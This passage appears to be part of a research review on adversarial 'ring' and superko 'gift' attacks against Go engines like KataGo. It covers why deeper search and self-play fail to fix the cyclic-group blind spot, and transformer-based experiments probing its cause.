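If the networks used Wu's sum and lacked only a record of visited stones, learning to keep that record should have fixed their errors on every kind of ring at once. They seem to have learned something narrower. This fits a collection of heuristics better than a single rule with one missing step, although training may never have found that step. The argument about a near-copy of the true concept also depends on a counting rule that nobody has yet found in a network.

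### Why more search does not remove the weakness

An engine can't follow every line of play to the end, so its search relies on the network to judge each new position. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, almost every line the search examines will look like a win for the engine. The exceptions are lines that reach the capture or come very close to it.

The search can easily miss these lines. Wu notes that when all moves look equally good, KataGo's selection formula divides the playouts roughly in proportion to the moves' policy probabilities. Out of *N* playouts, the number that follow one particular line of *d* moves is then about

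$$N\,p_1\,p_2\cdots p_d$$

where each *p* is the policy probability of one move in the line. If every move has a probability of 10%, a three-move line gets its first playout after about 1,000 playouts, and an eight-move line after about 100 million. These probabilities are invented, and many real moves are more likely than that. But the example shows why each extra move before the capture can make the danger much harder to find.

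The search also has to reach the capture more than once, because one bad result barely changes an average over thousands of good ones. After the search first finds the capture, the formula favours that line, but correcting the evaluation of the current position takes many more playouts.

KataGo went wrong in these positions with 1,600 visits of search. The table shows in how many of them it ranked a winning move first when Wang and colleagues gave it more visits.

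| Visits | Ten positions | Six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search helps, but not consistently. In one of the ten positions, KataGo's first choice was a winning move at 50,000 visits but an inconclusive one at 100,000. At 500,000 visits, its first choice was still inconclusive in one position and losing in another. Even a three-move trap can require hundreds of thousands of visits, although a strong engine would easily find an ordinary capture at that distance.

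The adversary also adapts to deeper search. In its wins against ten million visits, the trap closed about two moves earlier, on average, than in its wins against 1,600, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. None of the traps at ten million visits was shorter than five moves. In the example with 10% probabilities, two extra moves would multiply the required search by 100.

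Part of the increase could come from selection. A deep search escapes the easier traps, so the sample of the adversary's wins excludes those games. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small, since the adversary won about three quarters of its games at that setting.

In the discussion under *Beyond the board*, the pseudonymous writer gwern suggested a similar mechanism for some later attacks. The attack delays the collapse until it is too far ahead for the network to anticipate, and the search then neglects the lines that lead to it because the network gives them low values. This describes the search failure well, but distance alone cannot explain the ring attack, because changing a stone or two to break the ring can restore KataGo's judgement without shortening the fight.

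Wang and colleagues tested five positions from KataGo's losses to the fully trained adversary, and even a billion visits did not save KataGo in any of them. That is roughly a hundred times what engines typically use in tournaments against each other. They concluded that search alone is unlikely to remove the weakness without a major advance in hardware.

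## What self-play leaves unlearned

An engine that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If it wrongly rates a large ring as safe, its opponent does too and has no reason to attack. The mistake goes unpunished, so the training games contain little that would correct it. This can explain why engines that mastered almost everything else in Go never learned to judge rings. It does not explain why separately built engines all made the same mistake, and attempts to fix KataGo show that a lack of examples was only part of the problem.

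### How two copies share a mistake

The value output is trained to predict who wins when the engine plays itself. Suppose correct play would capture a ring of stones, but both copies of the engine overlook the capture in 95 games out of 100. If the ring decides the game, its owner wins about 95% of the time, so a 95% estimate is accurate for self-play. The estimate is wrong only against an opponent who knows how to capture the ring, and self-play never provides one.

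A position that Wang and colleagues built by hand shows how far self-play results can be from the truth. Black has several disconnected groups and can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of the groups, Black connects them at once. Otherwise, Black connects any two. Once all the groups are joined, Black captures a large white group. When KataGo plays itself from this position, Black loses 40% of the games, probably because a single missed reply ruins the plan. A network trained on those results would learn that Black has a 60% chance of winning a position it should never lose.

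Search corrects some such errors. When a capture is only a move or two away, the search usually finds it, and the network learns from the result that such a group is in danger. The search can then detect the danger slightly earlier, because the network evaluates the later position more accurately. Self-play improves an engine in ordinary fights by repeating this process many times. To improve the engine's handling of rings in the same way, self-play would need a steady supply of games in which a ring comes close to capture.

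Wu estimates that large rings not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. As far as he can tell, a notable case occurs in top professional play only once every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news.

A rough calculation shows how little such games count in training. Take Wu's upper limit of one game in a thousand. Suppose the ring is on the board for a fifth of each such game, and the network gives the eventual winner only a 1% chance throughout that time. Each of those positions adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the value term that training minimises. Averaged over all positions, the error costs

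$$0.001 \times 0.2 \times 4.6 \approx 0.0009$$

Raising the probability of the correct result from 70% to 70.1% in every ordinary position would reduce the training loss by 0.0014. A barely noticeable improvement in ordinary play therefore reduces the loss more than completely correcting the errors in ring positions. The calculation also assumes that the ring's owner loses all of these games, which would not happen if both sides overlooked the danger.

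### What theory promises about self-play

Some idealised forms of self-play provably reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a game like Go, where one side's win is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit a player who follows an equilibrium strategy. One such form of self-play is *fictitious play*, which dates from 1951 and has each player choose the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far.

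Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. A player that trains only to beat its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back without improving. Suppose it instead trains to beat the average of all its past moves, which so far is 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. Paper is the best reply because it wins 50% of the time and loses only 20%. As the player keeps choosing paper, paper's share of the record grows until scissors becomes the better reply. In the long run all three shares approach one third, and no opponent can exploit that mixture.

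KataGo's training resembles this only loosely. Its newest networks play themselves, and training draws on a sliding window of recent games. According to Tseng and colleagues, the run had produced about 2.9 billion rows of training data by the time of Latest, and the window held about 68 million of them, just over 2%. The engine also never works out a best reply to its own play. It makes whatever improvements its search can find from the current position, but the ring attack needs a hundred or more moves of apparently bad play before it succeeds.

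Wang and colleagues cite two papers on whether this gap should matter in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) found that self-play may not converge in *non-transitive* games, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argued that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. If so, a very strong engine should rarely lose to an opponent that weaker players can beat.

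The adversary is such an opponent. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence of significant non-transitivity even at KataGo's level. Their result shows that an engine's rating against strong players can be a very poor predictor of how it will do against a weak player trained specifically to beat it. It does not show that Czarnecki and colleagues are wrong about matches between strong players, where ratings still predict results well.

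The ring weakness also differs from the endless cycling between strategies in rock-paper-scissors, because KataGo seems never to have encountered the threat often enough to learn it. No published result suggests that it once evaluated rings correctly and then lost that ability. In the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang noted that some specialists consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play can leave a player exploitable. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might discover strategies like the ring attack and so remove the weakness, but they did not test this in Go.

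### Why the engines err in the same way

The rarity of rings explains why self-play didn't correct the error in any one engine, but not why KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudged rings in the same way. With so few examples to learn from, separate networks could have made different errors, one treating rings as safe and another as weak. An engine that underrated its own rings would waste moves defending them, but it would be hard to trap.

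Something must therefore push the networks toward the same prediction. Wu suggests that convolutional networks easily learn a way of counting liberties that fails only on large loops. A simple tendency to treat large loops as safe would have the same effect, and it depends less on the network's design. Either bias could last only while such loops were rare, because frequent losses would correct it.

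Large threatened rings are also rare in human games, but strong players judge them correctly the first time they see one, because they count a ring's liberties as they would any other group's. Rarity alone therefore does not explain the engines' errors. A shortage of examples does harm only if the learner's usual method fails on the missing cases.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training games

KataGo's developers soon tested the effect of rarity. From mid-December 2022, about 0.08% of the self-play games in the public training run started from positions where a ring attack was already under way. Wu selected the positions from the original adversary's games. He also spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, varying the same group's number of liberties or the number of its eyes that look unsafe but are real. The share of these games later grew to a few tenths of a percent, as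 online players found other kinds of ring.

Two months after the change, Wu reported that the policy and value outputs had shifted dramatically for many ring positions, and each new network was still improving. The original adversary had won every game against the last 60-block network from before the change. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the 60-block network of May 2023 beat the same adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search, and in all 400 games with 1,600 visits. Only the last eighth of that network's training had used seeded self-play.

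The improvement appeared in networks of different sizes. KataGo's training run also produced 40-block networks and a newer 18-block design, all trained on the same self-play games. The adversary's win rate dropped sharply against all three, at about the same pace relative to the amount of training data. The 18-block results show only part of the change, because the first 18-block network came out several months after seeding began.

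This small addition worked even though 0.08% is close to Wu's upper limit for how often these rings occur naturally. Wu inferred from the networks' rapid progress that the natural rate had been much lower. The added games were probably also more useful than natural ones. They began with the ring already in danger, so the search had a better chance of finding the capture, and the contrasting examples taught the network which details determine whether a ring is captured.

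These results strongly support the view that the error lasted so long because cyclic groups are rare in self-play. They don't show that the networks had learned a correct general rule, because the original adversary tested only the kinds of cyclic group it could produce.

### Retraining the attack

Wang and colleagues then trained the original adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against two of the newer 60-block networks. It went on to win 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in the game the researchers published, the ring was in the middle of one side rather than in the corner as before.

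The retrained adversary did much worse against other networks. It won 51 of 400 games, or 12.75%, against an 18-block KataGo network at 4,096 visits. The two networks had learned from the same self-play games, yet the adversary's win rate fell by almost three quarters when it moved from one to the other. Its win rate against Latest had also dropped, to 56%.

Like the attacker, KataGo had learned little about rings in general. Its defence stopped the original attack almost completely but failed against a variation that any competent human would counter in the same way as the original.

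Wang and colleagues estimated by eye from the training curve that reaching a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network might take about 10,000 GPU-days. This suggested that more seeded training could eventually make an attack require too much compute to be practical. Later attacks needed much less compute, even though KataGo had trained for longer. Tseng and colleagues trained two more ring attacks, each starting from the retrained adversary. The first targeted KataGo's strongest network of December 2023 and always built nearly the same shape inside the ring.

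In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May, the same attack won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits. The researchers then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring. After 293 GPU-days of further training, this adversary won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

| KataGo network | Ring attack | Visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained original | 4,096 | 47% |
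| May 2023 | Retrained original | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Enlarged ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Enlarged ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The enlarged-ring program did better than the previous attack against the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%. The higher numbers in the last two rows therefore do not mean that KataGo's defence had become weaker. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier training run had settled by chance on a narrow attack that was hard to improve.

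Kellin Pelrine, who had learned the original attack by hand, found the enlarged ring easier too. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, he used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after two failed attempts. With the fixed inner shape, he needed more than 20 attempts to win once at 512 visits. In that win, he gave KataGo another threat to answer at the critical moment by threatening to cut off a valuable part of the group while also filling one of the ring's liberties.

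### The gift attack

One new adversary wins without relying on rings. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games by getting KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo played at 512 visits, a setting the researchers estimate is superhuman.

The trick depends on the *superko* rule, a broader version of the ko rule that forbids any move recreating an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo has a single stone inside the adversary's area and adds a second beside it. The adversary captures both by playing one stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but superko forbids this because it would restore the position from before KataGo added its second stone. The adversary uses the extra move to form a second eye, so a group that should have died is permanently safe.

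In one published game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206 it repeatedly offered two stones, at first without harm. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, after which another such offer there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made one at move 344 anyway and repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366. The adversary won by 10.5 points, a much smaller margin than a ring capture usually gives.

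KataGo had the information it needed to avoid this, because it trained under superko rules and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. The gift would have gained nothing even without the rule. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from these games, so seeded training on rings probably did not cause the problem.

The gift attack is much less effective against deeper search. Pelrine reproduced it when KataGo played without search, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. After Wu added examples to the training games, the adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0% over 200 games. The attack still shows that self-play had left at least one other serious mistake uncorrected.

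### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had added only a small number of positions, to avoid weakening its ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive defence, starting from Latest. In each round they trained the engine against the most recent adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved engine. During the defence phase, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, so ring attacks were no longer rare.

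Each engine soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained against, but rarely all of them. After nine rounds, the final adversary still won 59% of games against the final engine at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Even at the deeper setting, the engine lost far too often to a strategy that a human could easily counter. The adversary had trained against at most 512 visits, so its attack carried over to much deeper search.

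In the experiment, engines generally kept beating all the earlier adversaries, and later adversaries also beat the earlier engines. This differed from the cycle that a commenter under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* had said could occur, in which an engine learns to avoid rings in one corner, the attacker moves to another, and the engine forgets the first lesson while learning the second. The training window in the experiment was large enough to keep games from every previous round, which probably helped the engine remember. The engine still had trouble because each new version of the attack was unfamiliar.

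A failed attack in this experiment could also make an engine look safer than it was. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their own targets at 16 visits or more, but the final adversary beat the engines from all nine rounds. Those three targets had probably resisted the earlier attacks because the attackers were weak.

The final engine had lost some of its ordinary strength. At 4,096 visits each, Latest beat it in 66% of games, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The loss is small compared with KataGo's lead over humans, but it would matter to developers of an engine that people use mainly for analysis.

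Rarity is not the whole explanation, because the engine still failed on new kinds of ring after training on thousands of ring attacks. The experiment doesn't settle whether much more training of this kind would work. The defence phases took 282 GPU-days, about 1.3% of the same researchers' estimate for training Latest. The attack phases took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as many, so a way to produce varied attacks with less compute would make a longer contest possible.

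### Why new attacks kept using rings

Most of the successful adversaries could already use the ring attack when their training began. All nine in the contest descended from the original adversary, as did the programs that beat KataGo's official networks with rings. Improving that attack through training was easier than finding a new one.

Tseng and colleagues checked whether this was the only reason by training another adversary against the final engine from the nine rounds. They started it from an early version of the original program, which captured large groups that were mostly not rings. The new adversary still learned to use rings, with many of its own stones in atari around them, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. But the gift adversary started from the same early version and found a different weakness, so the starting point does not fully determine what a program learns.

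Having to beat deeper search probably also pushes adversaries towards rings. Both the gift attack and the original team's passing attack lose their effect as the victim searches more. Some ring attacks still work because the victim can miss the coming capture until it is too late to prevent. Other ring attacks fail against deeper search. The adversary that left its stones in atari won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and another ring attack's win rate fell from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096.

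The attackers returned to rings, which is strong evidence that neither defence fixed the underlying problem. It is weaker evidence that rings are the engines' only major weakness, because most of the attackers began their search close to a ring.

### KataGo since the 2024 tests

KataGo has changed a great deal since Tseng and colleagues tested it. They attacked the 18-block network because supporting the larger and stronger 28-block networks, which KataGo had begun releasing in May 2024, would have taken more engineering. On 8 April 2026, KataGo announced a "very strong large model" from the contributors hzy and ZhiziGo. Judging by its name, the model has 40 blocks with 768 channels, three times as many channels as Latest.

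The public training run has since moved to transformer networks. In an update of 15 September 2026, KataGo described their training as apparently "fast and healthy". AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* says the new networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but AI Sensei is a company that sells game analysis, and its announcement does not mention rings.

The 2024 win rates do not measure how vulnerable the current networks are. These networks may have learned to handle many more kinds of cyclic group, but the earlier 60-block network showed that greater playing strength does not guarantee this. Running the old adversaries against them would test only known attacks. A proper test would be to train a new adversary against one of the current networks and measure how much computing power it takes to win.

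## Testing the explanation on an engine without a convolutional network

If the blind spot comes from passing information between neighbouring points, an engine whose network connects distant points directly might not have it. David Wu said beforehand that such a test could go either way. Tseng and colleagues built such an engine, and it lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attack. They concluded that convolution is not the cause and that self-play is a likely one. Their experiment shows that the weakness can arise without convolution, but it is much weaker evidence about self-play, because the new engine also learned through self-play.

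### How a vision transformer reads the board

A *vision transformer* divides its input into small square patches and lets every patch draw information from every other patch in a single layer. In this engine each patch is two points wide, so a full-size board, padded with one extra row and column, becomes 100 patches. In each layer, patch *i* receives a weighted average of what all the patches offer:

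$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here *v*<sub>j</sub> is the information from patch *j*, and *s*<sub>ij</sub> is a score for how relevant it is to patch *i*. The network computes both from the contents of the patches. Information can therefore pass between stones on opposite sides of a ring in one step.

This could let the network avoid the double counting that Wu suspects. If a patch gives equal weight to every patch of its own group and none to the rest, each of those patches enters the average once, however many routes around the ring connect them. If four liberties are spread over ten patches, the average is 0.4, and multiplying by ten gives the correct total.

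But the network must first work out which patches belong to the group, and whether two distant stones are connected depends on all the stones between them. The easiest method to learn may again be to pass information from each patch to the next, so a transformer may learn Wu's shortcut even though it could avoid it. Over 16 layers, information could travel 16 patches this way, or about 32 points, which is far enough to go around many rings.

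### Training and size

The engine keeps KataGo's input features, output layers and search, and replaces only the network layers between input and output. Tseng and colleagues trained it by self-play from random weights. All its training games came from transformer networks, so it could not have learned a convolutional engine's errors from the data.

The researchers first trained a 4-layer network, then an 8-layer one, and finally a 16-layer one. Each larger network started from random weights, learned from games the smaller ones had played, and then generated its own games. The earlier games gave the 16-layer network about 139 million rows of training data. As a control, the researchers trained a small convolutional network by self-play with similar settings.

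| Network | Depth | Parameters | Training, in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer engine | 16 layers | 29 million | 563 |
| Convolutional control | 10 blocks | 3 million | 121 |
| KataGo's Latest | 40 blocks | 47 million | 21,681 |

The transformer's 563 GPU-days are an estimate of how much compute training would have taken with efficient settings. The researchers actually used 1,247 because they ran the network at a higher numerical precision than it needed. Either figure is a small fraction of KataGo's training.

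### How strong the engine is

The researchers played the engine against four KataGo networks at various search settings and calculated Elo ratings from the results. With 32,768 visits per move, the engine rated 1,125 points above Latest without search. Adding this to the earlier estimate for Latest gives 3,863, just below 3,877, the highest rating any human had reached by May 2024. At 65,536 visits, the estimate is 3,974. *Vision transformer* gives the engine's rating at 32,768 visits as 3,877, apparently a mix-up with the human record.

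Results against people are roughly consistent with this. On the Go server KGS, a version using 65,536 visits played 1,000 ranked games and reached ninth place. It split its search across 64 threads, which weakens its play somewhat, and the researchers put its rating at 3,848.

Because strong professionals rarely play on KGS, the team also paid two of them to play against this version. The engine beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, then won a rematch by four points after Li agreed to avoid the opening that had decided the first game. Li had only five minutes per game plus overtime.

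Three games are too few to show whether the engine is superhuman, so that claim depends on the Elo calculation. The engine's exact strength matters little here, since an ordinary amateur can defend against the ring attack.

### The original adversary, unchanged

The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo's convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues compare this with its win rates of 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

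The adversary's win rates are similar, but the transformer used only 512 visits per move, while Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo used tens of thousands. The transformer needs far more than 512 to match the best humans, and more search usually lowers the adversary's win rate. Still, the adversary plays like a beginner and should almost never win. Four of its published wins have margins between 86.5 and 130.5 points.

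The transformer also runs inside KataGo's software, so the adversary's search could presumably query the network it was playing, which it could not do with Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. If it did and still won only 2.5% of games, wrong predictions of the opponent's moves are unlikely to be the main reason for its low win rates elsewhere.

### An adversary retrained against the transformer

Tseng and colleagues then continued training the original adversary against the transformer. They started the transformer at 1 visit and repeatedly doubled its search up to 2,048 visits. The retrained adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, 32 times the training maximum.

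An engine that lost one game in 40 to the original program lost about four in five to a retrained one, even with 128 times as much search. An engine can evidently have a severe weakness even if the original adversary rarely beats it, and this may be true of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

Retraining the adversary took an estimated 409 GPU-days, almost three quarters of what was needed to train the transformer it attacked. With the adversary's original training included, the total is 2,632 GPU-days, or 4.7 times the transformer's. An attacker could have used that much compute to train an ordinary engine stronger than the transformer. The result is good evidence that transformers can have this blind spot, but not that exploiting them takes little compute.

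The new adversary tends to get the transformer to form a ring in the centre, with a small group inside and little open space left on the board. In one published game, the adversary claims the centre at move 17 and completes its inner group by move 49. The transformer surrounds that group and closes the ring at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captures the inner stones, which would normally save the ring, but the adversary plays in the space they left and forms a new inner group. By move 283 the ring cannot be saved, and the adversary captures it at move 335.

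Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, with the engine playing at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues call this the easiest of the attacks he copied for their paper. By move 56 he had loosely surrounded a square group, modelled on some of the original adversary's wins. He then gave the stones outside the ring plenty of liberties, so that the engine would have to detect the danger early. The engine's position was lost after move 208, and it resigned at move 244. The researchers published this one win without an overall record, so a success rate can't be calculated.

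### The convolutional control

The adversary retrained against a transformer also did well against the convolutional control, so its attack is evidently not specific to transformers.

Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and neither showed signs of recovering. As they grew stronger at ordinary Go, they lost more often to the original adversary. The transformer's vulnerability fell each time the researchers switched to a larger network with random weights, then rose again as the new network trained on the earlier games.

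The convolutional control became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer. Tseng and colleagues suggest that transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength. With one training run of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

### Whether sixteen layers were enough

The retrained adversary still beat the transformer on 13 by 13 boards, close to the 12 by 12 size at which the original adversary begins to beat KataGo. This is evidence against the idea that the transformer lost because it was too shallow to analyse a large ring. If that were the cause, it should have coped better on small boards, where rings are shorter.

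The researchers also built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black is winning. Over ten trials at 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%. KataGo reacts to broken rings the same way, so the two kinds of network seem to share a specific error about loops. At 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly, giving White only a 6.5% chance.

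One hand-made position cannot show how often the error occurs, but it makes lack of depth a poor explanation. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few more layers would help, but they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

### From "not convolution" to self-play

Tseng and colleagues write that convolutional architectures "are not the cause of the cyclic vulnerability", but they showed only that the vulnerability can occur without convolution. Convolution could still cause KataGo's error, while something else causes the same error in a transformer. The researchers accept that each engine might be vulnerable for a different reason, though they think a shared cause is more likely.

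The researchers name self-play as a likely remaining cause because an engine that plays only copies of itself may never explore the strategies that would expose its mistakes. This argument by elimination requires a complete list of possible causes, and the engines also share neural networks trained by small corrections and training games in which threatened cyclic groups are rare. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers more cautiously attribute the vulnerability to either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general.

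Their experiment changed the network and kept self-play. To learn what self-play contributes, someone has to change the training and keep the network.

### Networks trained on human games

An experiment at Academia Sinica in Taiwan comes close to this. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million online games between strong human amateurs (7 to 9 dan). One network had ten convolutional blocks, and the other was a hybrid with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. Neither used self-play for full-size Go.

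The team took 24 positions with rings from the original adversary's games against KataGo and let the adversary play on from each one 30 times. The engine had to save its ring to win. The attack succeeded in about 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the hybrid.

The researchers also compared both networks' predictions of who would own each point, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. A network that is certain of the wrong owner has a squared error of 4. Over the 24 games, the convolutional network's squared error averaged 2.58 and the hybrid's averaged 1.07. In many of the games, the convolutional network's error was above 3.5, so it was confidently wrong about the ring.

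The convolutional network's failures are a serious problem for the idea that self-play alone causes the blind spot. The network learned from players who could judge a ring correctly, but their games probably contained too few threatened rings to teach it to do the same. The rarity of these positions could therefore cause the error whether a network trains on self-play or on other players' games. However, these networks were far weaker than KataGo's best, so some of the losses may be due to ordinary weakness in fighting.

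Both networks trained on the same games, so the gap between them is evidence that design matters. The full version of *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* gives results for each of the 24 positions, and the hybrid did better in all of them. Its rate ranged from 0% to 50%, compared with 20% to about 97% for the convolutional network.

The size of the gap is less certain. The adversary had built these rings against a convolutional engine, so they may be unusually well suited to fooling convolutional networks. The adversary also had no chance to adapt to the hybrid, and the transformer engine's losses rose steeply once an adversary trained against that engine. The test also started from finished rings, so it does not show whether the hybrid would have built one in a complete game.

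The two experiments together cover only part of the comparison:

| Network | Trained by self-play | Trained on human games |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Lost to the original adversary (KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo) | Attack succeeded in 70% of games from ring positions |
| Hybrid | Not tested on rings in these experiments | Attack succeeded in 24% of games from ring positions |
| Vision transformer | Lost 78% to a retrained adversary | Not tested in these experiments |

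The percentages in different columns are not comparable, because the adversaries and starting positions differed.

### How both causes could work together

The error may require both a bias in the network and a gap in its training, as in Wu's original explanation. If so, replacing convolution would remove one source of bias but might leave another, such as a tendency to treat large loops as safe, which ordinary self-play would not correct. The hybrid could then do better than a convolutional network but still be vulnerable.

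A combination of convolution and self-play explains the evidence better than either cause alone. It is also harder to refute, since almost any mixture of results could fit some combination of the two, so the explanation is useful only if someone measures how much each cause contributes.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most direct test would be to train the same network twice, once on human games and once by self-play, and then use equal compute to train a new adversary against each version. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play helps create the weakness, while Ju and colleagues think that training their hybrid by self-play could make it more resistant. The two versions would need similar playing strength, because a weak engine can lose a ring for other reasons.

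Another test would train a convolutional network and a transformer by self-play, adding the same number of ring positions to each network's training. Convolutional KataGo networks learned to resist familiar rings but often failed on new variations. If the transformer learned a rule that worked for rings of unfamiliar size and shape, its design would have helped it generalise. If it had to be trained on each variation separately, the weakness would probably have a more fundamental cause than convolution.

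Testing Wu's counting hypothesis requires a network that can remember which stones it has already visited. Researchers could add a layer that identifies each group exactly and lets its stones share information only with one another, counting every stone once. This would keep the network from counting liberties or eyes twice. If the network then learned to judge rings correctly from ordinary self-play, that would strongly support Wu's explanation. If it still rated doomed rings as safe, it might be relying on a general association between large loops and safety.

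The smaller versions of these experiments seem to need a manageable amount of compute. The convolutional control took 121 GPU-days to train, and training on human games usually takes less compute because the games already exist. Attacking each network would probably take more compute than training it.

### KataGo's own transformers

Much stronger transformer engines now exist. KataGo released its first official version with transformer support on 29 July 2026 and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. On 25 August it announced that self-play in its public training run would soon switch to them. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now kata1-tf3-b11c768, whose name suggests a transformer with 11 blocks. Tseng and colleagues had found transformers slower to train than convolutional networks and weaker for the same computing time, but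 KataGo's newer results supersede that finding.

KataGo's announcements of its transformer networks do not mention cyclic groups. A new attack on one of them would not isolate the effect of the design, because the public run added ring positions to its self-play in December 2022 and most of its games come from the years when its networks were convolutional. A KataGo transformer might resist the attack because of its design or because of the ring positions, and it might fail because it learned the error from the older games. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by training a convolutional network and a transformer on the same set of KataGo's public games, then using equal compute to attack each.
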